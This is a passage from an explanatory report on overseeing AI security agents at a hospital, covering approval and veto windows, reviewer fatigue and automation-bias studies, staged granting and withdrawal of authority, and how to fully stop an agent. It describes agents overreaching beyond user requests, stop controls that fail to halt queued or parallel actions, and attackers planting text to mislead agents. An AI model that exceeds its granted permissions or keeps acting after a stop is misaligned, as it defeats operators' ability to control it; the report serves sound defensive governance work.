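| Form | What the person sees | Time available | Errors they can catch | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The proposed action, the target and the evidence so far | No fixed limit, but a real attack continues meanwhile | Wrong actions, before they do harm | The analyst approves out of habit |
| Veto window | The same, with a countdown | The length of the window, less the time it takes to notice the request | Wrong actions that someone examines in time | Nobody opens the request, and the action goes ahead |
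| Review soon after | The action and its first effects | Until the harm becomes lasting | Wrong actions that staff can still undo | The analyst closes cases in bulk because the actions have already happened |
| Audit of a sample | The whole case, including later events | Days or weeks | Repeated mistakes and missed attacks, usually too late to help in that case | The auditor repeats the agent's reasoning, or nobody acts on the findings |

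Approval and veto windows cover only the actions an agent proposes, so a hospital could require approval for every containment and still never learn about the attacks its agent dismisses. The hospital should continue the random checks of closed alerts that it began in shadow mode, and add checks on the systems where a missed attack would do the most harm.

### How much one analyst can review

Suppose an analyst at the hospital needs four minutes to read a request, look up the machine and decide. At that rate, 120 requests would fill an eight-hour shift, leaving no time for breaks or investigations.

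Even 120 is too many, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average time before the analyst starts on a request:

average wait = 4 minutes × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the analyst's time that requests take up.

| Requests per shift | Share of the analyst's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 96 | 80% | 8 minutes |
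| 108 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 38 minutes |

These are long-run averages, so a single shift may end before the queue gets that long. But an analyst with 114 requests, only six below the maximum, may already be too slow for an intruder who moves on within half an hour.

If requests double to 240, reviewing them at four minutes each will take 16 hours. An analyst who keeps that pace will finish the shift with 120 unread, and a request that arrives at the end will wait eight hours. Clearing the queue would leave two minutes for each request. The hospital's records would then look better, but the reviews would probably be worse.

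Now suppose 40 requests to isolate clinical computers arrive together at 2 a.m., when one analyst is on duty. The analyst decides the last one at 4:40, and the average wait is 82 minutes. If the cause is ransomware, most of the approvals will come too late, but if it is a faulty detection, the delay will have protected the hospital by keeping the computers connected. If the requests are grouped into a single decision, as they are when an agent reaches its action limit, the analyst can identify the cause by checking only a few machines.

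### When nobody watches the veto window

A veto window stops this share of wrong actions:

share stopped = share of requests examined in time × share of wrong actions the examiner recognises

If nobody examines the requests, the share is zero, and the agent takes the same actions it would have taken with full autonomy. This is slightly worse than full autonomy because the window also delays every correct action.

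An overloaded analyst provides little more oversight than an absent one. If 40 requests arrive together with a five-minute review window, an analyst who needs four minutes for each can review only one before the other 39 actions go ahead.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent waiting for approval should pause if nobody responds. With a veto window, the agent goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The hospital could require an analyst to acknowledge each request within a minute, and page a second person if nobody does. If the second person doesn't answer either, a rule written in advance should determine whether the agent waits or acts. If it acts, the hospital should record the action as autonomous and have someone review it as soon as possible. The hospital should also track how many requests an analyst opened, because having a veto policy doesn't show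 that anyone was available to use it.

### What experiments have found about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. The most relevant evidence comes from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 reported emails. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts.

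The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono gave each analyst two made-up verdicts, "harmless" for a real attack and "malicious" for a harmless email.

| Analysts' mistake | Saw the agent's verdict | Worked without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the attack that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Condemned the harmless email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |

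Analysts who saw the agent's verdict were far more likely to miss an attack. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw that verdict were six percentage points more likely to judge the email malicious than analysts who did not. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, because this difference was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher. Even without the agent, analysts judged about half of these harmless emails malicious, so an approval step could let many wrong actions through without any automation bias.

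Bono recommends that analysts skip emails the agent has judged harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. This saves a lot of time, but nobody catches the attacks the agent misses. The same data support having analysts audit a sample without seeing the agent's verdict, since analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of the disguised attacks, while those who saw its verdict caught 54%.

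Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from approving too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary approval requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A hospital analyst who spent four minutes on each request would reach 50 requests less than halfway through a shift.

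The testers were not security analysts or working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than hospital staff would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The drop over a session is still a warning, because the later requests an analyst reviews can be as dangerous as the earlier ones.

Reviewers may not notice when they miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they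 missed it. If careful review of a containment request took 10.8 minutes, a reviewer could handle only 44 requests in an eight-hour shift.

An obvious failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

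Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds supervising an agent that handled everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action let through about 40% of those seven. People who first wrote their own rules saw only about 11 requests but let through about 60%, mostly by approving them when asked. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

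People don't always defer to AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students disagreed with security advice more often when it came from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. A hospital should therefore measure how its own analysts respond to AI advice instead of relying on a rate measured among coding testers.

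### What makes a review informative

An approval rate can't provide that measurement. If analysts approve 99% of requests, the agent may be nearly always right, or the analysts may have stopped reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. Agreement is also weak evidence that the agent is accurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working SOC, notes that the SOC's analysts could not judge accuracy independently because the assistant's reasoning had influenced them.

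In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This reduces the agent's influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated a measurement from tissue samples before seeing AI advice. They then moved their estimate to the AI's side of a medical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

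Approval requests also have to show more than the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. An analyst who sees only a request to isolate "PC-4417" can't tell that the computer releases blood-test results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The hospital's requests should show what the machine does, who is responsible for it, what would stop working if it were isolated, and how many similar requests are open.

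*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, in some cases because users had switched off requests they found overwhelming.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors how their products communicate low confidence and missing information. There is little evidence about which signals help SOC analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested its signals in simulation and left testing with people for later work. Naming a specific gap in what is known is probably more useful than a percentage such as "87% confident", because a message like "Nobody has confirmed what this computer does" gives an analyst something to check.

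The hospital can test its analysts by adding requests that it knows are wrong and counting how many they refuse. The system must discard these requests even if an analyst approves them. The tests should resemble plausible mistakes, such as treating an engineer's night-time repair as an intrusion, because analysts can spot an absurd request without examining the evidence. The tests should also include real attacks marked as harmless.

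Planted cases are particularly useful with an accurate agent. If 99% of its requests are correct, an analyst who reviews 96 in a shift will see about one wrong request per shift, which is too few to keep anyone alert or to measure their performance quickly. An analyst who catches 15 of 20 planted cases has a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so the hospital should pool results across the team before drawing conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

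**Power to refuse without penalty.** An analyst who wrongly refuses a containment may take the blame for a ransomware attack, while one who wrongly approves a containment can point to the agent's recommendation. Managers can reduce this imbalance by judging a refusal on the evidence available at the time. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving, so an analyst who can approve with one click should not have to write a paragraph to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

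*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. For the hospital, 96 requests a shift would be a more realistic limit than 120. Slowing the agent during a real attack could be dangerous, so the hospital needs a second analyst on call for when the queue grows.

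This limit conflicts with what many practitioners want from AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in or manage SOCs. Most thought language models should lean towards false alarms and leave people to verify them. The same group rated over-reliance as the most serious risk. More false alarms give reviewers more to read, and the resulting fatigue makes over-reliance more likely.

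### Keeping analysts able to work without the agent

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of an automated system lose the practice they need to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents are now losing practice in the same way.

The evidence on skill loss in SOCs is mostly opinion. One analyst in the interviews compared the expected loss to people forgetting how to read a map. Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicts that 75% of SOC teams will lose basic analysis skills by 2030, according to The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* But AI can also teach. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts detected phishing and intrusions better with a language model's help, and some of the improvement remained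 when they worked alone. The study was short and tested beginners, so it doesn't show what happens to experienced analysts over several years.

All four forms of oversight would weaken if the people responsible for them lost their skills. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who knows the agent well but has forgotten how to read the logs may therefore be a poor reviewer.

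Junior analysts have the most to lose because agents take over the simple alerts they would have learned from. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reports that Gartner expects automation to reduce junior roles while making SOCs more dependent on senior staff. A hospital that stops training junior analysts will eventually have to hire its reviewers elsewhere.

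Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people. The hospital could give analysts one alert in ten without the agent's findings, then compare the two verdicts. This would give the analysts practice and serve as a blind audit. The agent could still contain the fastest attacks while the analyst investigates, provided the analyst doesn't see its findings.

The hospital should also switch the agent off for a planned shift a few times a year. Staff would then have to use the ordinary tools to find an intruder, isolate a machine and reconnect it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how defence continues when AI tools fail or produce unreliable results. This will show whether anyone still remembers how to do these tasks, at a time when forgetting does little harm.

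### Whether approval still helps when the agent is more accurate

The earlier cost formula assumed that a person always judges correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer stops only a share s of wrong actions. When an alert is false, asking for approval then saves s × C on average, where C is the cost of a wrong containment. With L still the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, the agent should act alone when:

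p > (s × C) ÷ (s × C + L)

| What the agent would isolate | Reviewer stops every wrong action | Reviewer stops half | Reviewer stops 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Patient-records server | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| Equipment whose isolation could injure patients | 94% | 89% | 70% |

The 14% column uses roughly the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. The thresholds would be lower if the reviewer also refused some correct actions.

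These numbers support the case against requiring human approval. A reviewer who stops few wrong actions still delays every correct one. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943. But the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked.

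An agent can be more accurate than its reviewers overall and still make many wrong containments. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent identified 97.1% of real attacks, compared with the paper's typical range of 85–90% for experienced analysts. But it correctly dismissed only 73.4% of harmless alerts, within the 70–80% range given for people. Human approval could prevent needless disconnections in cases like the 85 of 319 harmless alerts that the agent wrongly flagged.

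The reviewer's overall accuracy matters less than whether they catch the agent's particular mistakes. Anthropic's testers had little information that the automated check lacked. A hospital analyst can get such information by calling the ward, and an attacker who has planted text to mislead the agent will find it harder to influence that call.

For office laptops, approval probably stops adding safety long before the agent is perfect, because delay does much more harm than a mistake. For equipment that could injure patients, the fall from 94% to 70% reflects a bad reviewer, and treating it as permission for the agent to act would be reckless. The hospital should keep approval for that equipment, whatever the law requires. If planted tests show that reviewers still miss most wrong requests, the hospital should remove the agent's ability to disconnect the equipment. Anthropic still recommends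 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its automated check did far better than the testers.

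## Widening authority in stages and withdrawing it

The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest for office laptops, but the hospital still should not grant that authority everywhere at once. Railway moved from a trial to enforcement within two hours and shut down its own customers' databases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back, but leave the criteria to each organisation.

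### Five stages for one action

The procedure below covers one action, isolating an office laptop for four hours. Suppose 5,000 of the hospital group's 10,000 devices are office laptops. A protected machine is any device the agent needs approval to isolate.

| Stage | Entry criteria | What to measure | Who signs | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past incidents | Written pass marks for this action | Wrong targets, missed attacks, differences between runs | SOC manager | A failed case means fixing the agent and repeating the replay |
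| 2. Shadow mode | No replay run isolated a protected machine | Correct and wrong isolations, missed attacks, time saved | SOC manager | A proposal to isolate a protected machine |
| 3. Recommendations only | 300 correct isolations in a row in shadow mode, and missed attacks within the agreed limit | How many planted mistakes analysts refuse, and how long they take | SOC manager and help-desk manager | A new kind of mistake that shadow mode did not reveal |
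| 4. Veto window | Staff have stopped the agent and released test laptops in a drill | Requests opened in time, objections, time to restore a laptop | Head of security and the departments that use the laptops | A failed release, or requests that nobody opened |
| 5. Acting alone on 250 laptops | 30 days with a veto window and no failed release | The service measures described below | Executive sponsor, after advice from clinical staff | Two wrongful isolations in 30 days, or one of a protected machine |

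The hospital should set the pass marks before the replay begins, because a team that has spent months on an agent will be tempted to explain away a late mistake. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) gives an executive sponsor control of the criteria for production use and makes detection engineers responsible for the tests. This separation helps only if the sponsor sees the failed cases as well as the average score.

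Replay results need a breakdown by type of attack. The agent in *SIR-Bench* dismissed 83% of harmless alerts about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files. Its single source of logs recorded little of what ran inside a machine. Malicious files are a common reason to isolate a laptop, so the overall figure of 73% would have been too optimistic for the decision to isolate one. The benchmark's 794 cases are also variations on 129 incident patterns. A perfect score would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.4% if the cases were independent, but at 2.3% if each pattern counted once.

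In shadow mode, the hospital must measure missed attacks as carefully as wrongful isolations. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which alerts an analyst should see. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, so a hospital that counted only false alarms would have given it more authority. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught then disappeared from the analysts' queue.

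The recommendation stage mainly tests the staff, using planted mistakes, and the veto stage then tests whether they can undo real isolations. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing autonomous cyber defence, would suspend an agent's authority whenever a rehearsed rollback fails or takes too long, until the organisation has retested it.

Restricting the final stage to 250 laptops limits the harm the agent can do, but it also slows the collection of evidence. If the agent would isolate five laptops a day across the whole group of 5,000, it would isolate one every four days among 250, and reaching 300 isolations would take more than three years. The agent should therefore stay in shadow mode on the other 4,750, so that the hospital can keep testing its judgement there while using the small group to check that isolation, expiry and release work in practice. If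 both go well, the hospital can extend the agent's authority to 1,000 laptops and then to all 5,000.

### Why 300 clean actions take 60 days

By the 3 ÷ n rule, the length of a trial without mistakes is:

days = 3 ÷ (highest acceptable error rate × eligible actions per day)

A limit of 1% and five eligible actions a day gives 3 ÷ (0.01 × 5) = 60 days. An eligible action is one the agent would take if it had the authority, so alerts it dismisses do not count.

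The trial takes 60 days if the agent makes no mistakes, about 95 if it makes one, and about 126 if it makes two. Good agents will often need the extra time. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 actions without a mistake. The hospital should decide beforehand whether to allow an extension. Allowing one raises from 5% to about 7.5% the chance that an agent with a 1% error rate will pass, which seems acceptable because the hospital would reject fewer good agents.

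Waiting is also expensive if attacks are frequent. In the earlier invented example, leaving a compromised laptop for a person to handle costs $50,000 on average. If all five isolations a day would have been correct, waiting costs $250,000 a day and $15 million over the trial. The hospital could justify isolating laptops at far lower precision than 99%, so on cost alone it could end the trial after 30 actions without an error, which would take six days and put an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate.

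A six-day trial would probably miss events such as month-end payroll, and for laptops, the events a trial covers matter more than the exact number of actions. A hospital under heavy attack could reasonably move to the next stage after one full month, with 150 clean actions and a limit of 2%, while keeping the cap on simultaneous isolations low. It can also make the wait less harmful by showing analysts the agent's verdict as soon as they have recorded their own.

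By the same arithmetic, a trial is not feasible for the most dangerous equipment. The agent would need 49 correct actions in a row to clear the 94% threshold, which would take about four years if a case requiring action arose once a month.

### When the model or the attackers change first

If the vendor replaces its model every 30 days, the trial would end after 150 actions. The hospital can ask the vendor to keep the tested version available, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a way to return to a version known to work. But an old version kept indefinitely may have weaknesses that attackers have learned to exploit. It would be better to let the old version keep acting while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same alerts.

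The new version doesn't have to start from nothing. The earlier trial still provides evidence about the permissions, the limits and the release procedure, provided those have not changed. It also provides some evidence about judgement. Whenever the new version makes a mistake, either the old one made the same mistake or the two disagreed, so on the same cases:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

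Replaying past cases through a new version can compare it with the old one in hours instead of 60 days. Suppose the old version's error rate when isolating laptops is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, and the new version makes the same decision in all 300 past cases where the old one isolated a laptop. The two versions then disagree in at most about 1% of such cases, also with 95% confidence. Together, these limits put the new version's error rate on such cases at no more than about 2%, with at least 90% confidence.

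The comparison must also include alerts on which the old version took no action. If the SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and the old version isolates a laptop after five of them, a new version that does so after another 0.5% of alerts doubles isolations to ten a day. Analysts should review these additional isolations before the new version acts. If the vendor withdraws the old version before the comparison is finished, the agent should return to making recommendations only.

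Giving the agent a new tool or wider permissions requires more caution than giving it a new model with the same limits, because the agent may then be able to do harm it couldn't do before. After either expansion, the procedure should restart at replay, including the tests with deliberate faults. Vendors may also change a model without notice. Running the agent on the same 50 past incidents every week would give the hospital a chance to detect such a change.

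If attackers develop a method that tricks agents into isolating harmless machines, the hospital should go back to giving staff time to veto the agent's actions, or to having the agent only recommend them, until a red team has tried the method on the hospital's agent. If the new method instead helps intruders avoid detection, withdrawing authority would make the problem worse, because the agent is still useful against the attacks it recognises. The SOC needs another way to detect attacks that use the new method.

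Conditions inside the hospital can also call for withdrawing authority temporarily. Kang and colleagues describe an agent that isolates an important server because it mistakes mass file-renaming during an approved migration for ransomware. They would have the agent go back to only recommending actions whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. This would prevent the mistake, but an intruder who learned the maintenance schedule could attack while the agent was unable to act on its own. The hospital should withdraw authority only for the machines under maintenance and have an analyst watch them.

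### What published deployments report

No security vendor or customer seems to have published results for each stage of a staged release. Kang and colleagues used invented scenarios, not measurements from a live security operations center. Microsoft describes audit mode and gradual deployment but gives no error rates for each step.

The largest published deployment comes from Sophos (2026), which runs a managed security service for 40,000 customers. Over a year, AI closed 52% of cases without human intervention, and fully automated responses took 89 seconds from when a case was created. Analysts still decide high-stakes cases before any action. Sophos says its analysts continuously adjust the limits on the AI, but it does not report how often the AI dismissed a real attack, how many responses staff reversed, or how it decided to widen the AI's authority.

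Sophos's figures on speed and volume don't address any of the five concerns that, according to Vallabhaneni and colleagues, security chiefs consistently raise before authorising an autonomous agent. These are the consequences of false positives, whether staff can reverse actions, how to test containment safely, audit, and when a person must intervene.

Microsoft's account of the QNET case describes a single success in more detail. Defender decided to act 102 seconds after detection and completed the isolation 26 seconds later, for a total of 128 seconds. QNET's staff took no action in that time, and the isolation was set to release automatically. One case that a vendor chose to publish shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it goes wrong.

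### What to watch once the agent acts alone

The triggers below assume that the agent now covers all 5,000 laptops and makes about five isolations a day.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful isolations | An investigation may take days to confirm one | Five in 30 days: return to a veto window |
| Reversals by staff | Some wrongful isolations expire before anyone reverses them | Twice the usual weekly number: review every case |
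| Sudden bursts | Real ransomware also causes them | Four in one hour: page a person |
| Drift between versions | Old incidents may not resemble new attacks | A protected machine isolated in the weekly replay: return to shadow mode |
| Disagreement with an independent monitor | The monitor may be the one that is wrong | A clear rise above the rate in shadow mode: investigate |

Withdrawing authority after every mistake would be too strict. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would make at least one mistake in 78% of months, but five or more in only 2%. But an agent's permissions should make it impossible to isolate a protected machine, so if that happens even once, the agent should be stopped until someone has found the cause.

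Reversals are easy to count, but some undo correct actions. An employee who wants a laptop back may persuade the help desk to release it while an intruder still controls it. The count can also miss mistakes when isolation expires automatically, since a wrongly isolated laptop may reconnect after four hours without anyone reversing the isolation. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of isolations that nobody reversed.

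If isolations arrived at random, four or more would fall within the same clock hour less than once every 18 months. Real attacks also arrive in clusters, so a trigger set at four in an hour should page a person without stopping the agent. That person can check four laptops long before the agent reaches its limit of 40.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against system logs. Another vendor's detector could be one of them, although it and the agent may misread the same software update. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which sets out levels of autonomy for agents that manage computer networks, also calls for scheduled audits of repeated actions. If the agent has isolated the same laptop three times in a month, either it keeps making the same mistake or staff have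 failed to remove the intruder.

### How to stop the agent

Any analyst on shift should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, but restarting it should require the same signatures as the stage it will return to. The hospital also has to practise stopping it, because people often fail to use an available stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man caught in an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Passers-by walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. In cases involving AI agents where a stop had been possible, the technical means of stopping was usually missing.

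Pressing stop in an agent's own software may not halt all of its actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks for building agents. None reliably prevented every action after a stop. In some, a pause for approval held back one action but not another started at the same time. Khan recommends routing every action through a separate gate. Such a gate blocked all the failures in the tests, but it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

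Actions can also outlast the program that requested them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a remote queue that has already accepted a task. Cancelling the agent's work, ending its program and revoking its access token may all succeed, and the queued task can still run. In their tests, cancellation alone let a scheduled action through, while a block at the system receiving the command prevented it. For the hospital, a full stop would take five steps:

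1. Set the isolation service and the user directory to refuse new commands from the agent.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Cancel its tasks and clear its queues.
4. Use the services' own records to sort its recent actions into finished, not started and unknown.
5. Preserve its session and logs for investigators.

Revocation must also cover any credentials the agent passed to sub-agents, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) specifies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from removing its identity. Revoking the session is enough while staff investigate a run of mistakes. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the hospital should remove the identity, because other systems may still accept it.

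Kang and colleagues recommend at least two independent ways to stop an agent. The SOC might have a button in its console and a telephone number for the network team, who can block the agent at the isolation service. An intruder with a stolen analyst account could use the button to disable the agent just before an attack, so every stop should also page a second person.

Stopping the agent will leave some actions half done. When an account exists in both a company's own directory and Microsoft's cloud directory, Microsoft Defender disables it in both. If a stop interrupts a similar action by the hospital's agent, a thief using the account may lose access to office computers but keep access to email. An analyst should decide whether to finish or reverse each incomplete action. Zhu and Wang would never treat silence as proof that an action has stopped, so someone must check every action in the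 unknown group directly.

### Releasing laptops and working without the agent

Stopping the agent does not reconnect the laptops it has isolated. The isolation service should control when each isolation expires, so that it still ends on time if the agent is off. Staff need their own accounts for releasing laptops and a complete list of those isolated. Microsoft publishes a query that lists every device on which Defender has automatically applied certain protective policies. The hospital should have an equivalent query for isolation and test it before the veto stage.

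Suppose the agent's limits failed and it isolated 200 laptops after a routine software update. Staff should stop the agent before releasing any laptops, or it may isolate them again. They then check the laptops for signs of an attack, using evidence that does not depend on the faulty detection. If 190 laptops show no such signs, staff can release ten of them, watch those for 15 minutes, and release the other 180 if nothing happens. The ten laptops that did show signs of an attack stay isolated until an analyst has examined each one. Releasing all 200 together would be quicker, but it could reconnect an intruder.

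Meanwhile, the SOC has to do the agent's work. Approving five isolations a day takes an analyst only 20 minutes, but triage is a much larger job. If an agent closes 52% of cases, as at Sophos, stopping it more than doubles the number left for people. If the cases take similar amounts of time, an analyst who was busy 48% of the time would have no spare time, and by the earlier queueing formula the backlog would keep growing. The agent presumably closes the easier cases, so the increase in work may be smaller. Even so, a hospital that has cut its staff to match the agent's output will find it hard to switch the agent off.

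The hospital should therefore arrange on-call analysts in advance and keep a fixed script that isolates a laptop when a program rapidly encrypts its files. Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. These also protect the hospital if the vendor's model is unavailable. After a full stop, the agent should return to shadow mode and pass a replay of the incident that caused the stop.

### When stopping is the more dangerous choice

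Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. An escalator is usually safe once it stops, but a stopped security agent may leave an attack unchecked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That default is safe for a hospital only if a person can respond in time.

On the hospital's invented figures, stopping the agent and waiting for a person costs $250,000 a day, as much as 500 wrongful isolations at $500 each. If on-call analysts reduce that loss by nine tenths, stopping costs $25,000 a day, or as much as 50 wrongful isolations. The true break-even point is lower, because each mistake costs more once the help desk falls behind. A hospital with good on-call cover can therefore justify stopping its agent on much weaker evidence of a fault.

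The hospital can often withdraw only the authority that has become unsafe. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's scope, under terms agreed beforehand, where a full stop would cause significant loss. If the agent is misreading a software update, it could lose the power to isolate laptops with that update and keep its authority over the rest. If its logs arrive late, it could leave existing isolations in place and ask before adding new ones. But if an attacker may control the agent, the hospital should stop it completely, even during another attack, because the attacker could otherwise use the agent's remaining permissions.

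## Official rules, and who answers for errors

A hospital can test, limit and switch off its agent, but it can do much less about failures it has not seen, which its vendor or another customer may already know about. There is plenty of official guidance on this in 2026, but very little of it is binding, so a lot depends on what the hospital asks for before it buys.

### Why failures come to light late

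Suppose one isolation in 100,000 causes a serious accident. At five isolations a day, the hospital group would have one about every 55 years on average. A vendor with 1,000 customers of the same size would see one about every 20 days. The vendor would learn of the problem far sooner than any customer, but by then 1,000 organisations would already be running the product, and the vendor would decide whether to tell them. Releasing it to only ten customers would limit the harm, but the first accident would take more than five years to appear, on average.

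David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody knows enough about a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and by the time people do, they depend on it and changing it is expensive. A hospital that has cut its night shift because the agent runs overnight is in this position.

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) describes companies that add a permission for one task and leave it available for every other task the agent performs. Many of these companies can't list all their agents. Only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for AI agents, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

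### Three positions on when to deploy

**One option is to wait until the failures are understood.** The people most at risk from a wrong containment, such as patients, never agreed to the experiment. There is almost no public record on language-model security agents, and an organisation that comes to depend on one will struggle to withdraw it. These are strong reasons to keep an agent away from equipment that could injure someone. But if everyone waits, some failures will stay unknown, because shadow mode can test an agent's judgement while only live use shows what its actions break.

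**Deploying an agent within limits** lets a hospital gather evidence about it while keeping the harm from its mistakes tolerable. For example, the agent might be allowed to isolate only office laptops, for a few hours at a time. But limits tend to loosen, sometimes because a vendor changes a default, and experience with laptops reveals little about servers. And if each organisation keeps its mistakes private, others can't learn from them.

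Defenders should deploy agents quickly because attackers already use them, and the fastest intrusions leave no time for a person to respond. A small clinic with no night analysts has nobody to respond overnight unless it uses an agent. Delay also harms people, though nobody can identify the ransomware attack that an agent would have stopped.

The third position is right about the threat, but it confuses how quickly a hospital deploys an agent with how quickly the agent acts. A hospital that spends two months testing an agent still ends up with one that acts in seconds. Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to hospitals. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker moves on to another victim, but a hospital whose own agent crashes a server still has to treat patients.

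The second position seems best for office computers, provided the limits are real and somebody collects the results. A small clinic could reasonably move faster than the hospital group, preferably with a narrow product that has already run on many networks.

### The six-agency guidance

The fullest official statement is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from four other countries published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Crowell & Moring call it the first guidance from the five countries' alliance on agents specifically. It covers agents built on language models in any line of work and sorts their risks into five categories. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

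| Risk | What the agencies mean by it | How it might arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The agent can isolate servers because it inherited an administrator's role |
| Design and configuration | Unsafe choices at set-up, such as unvetted components or poorly separated networks | An add-on for scheduling keeps the broad access it received on the first day |
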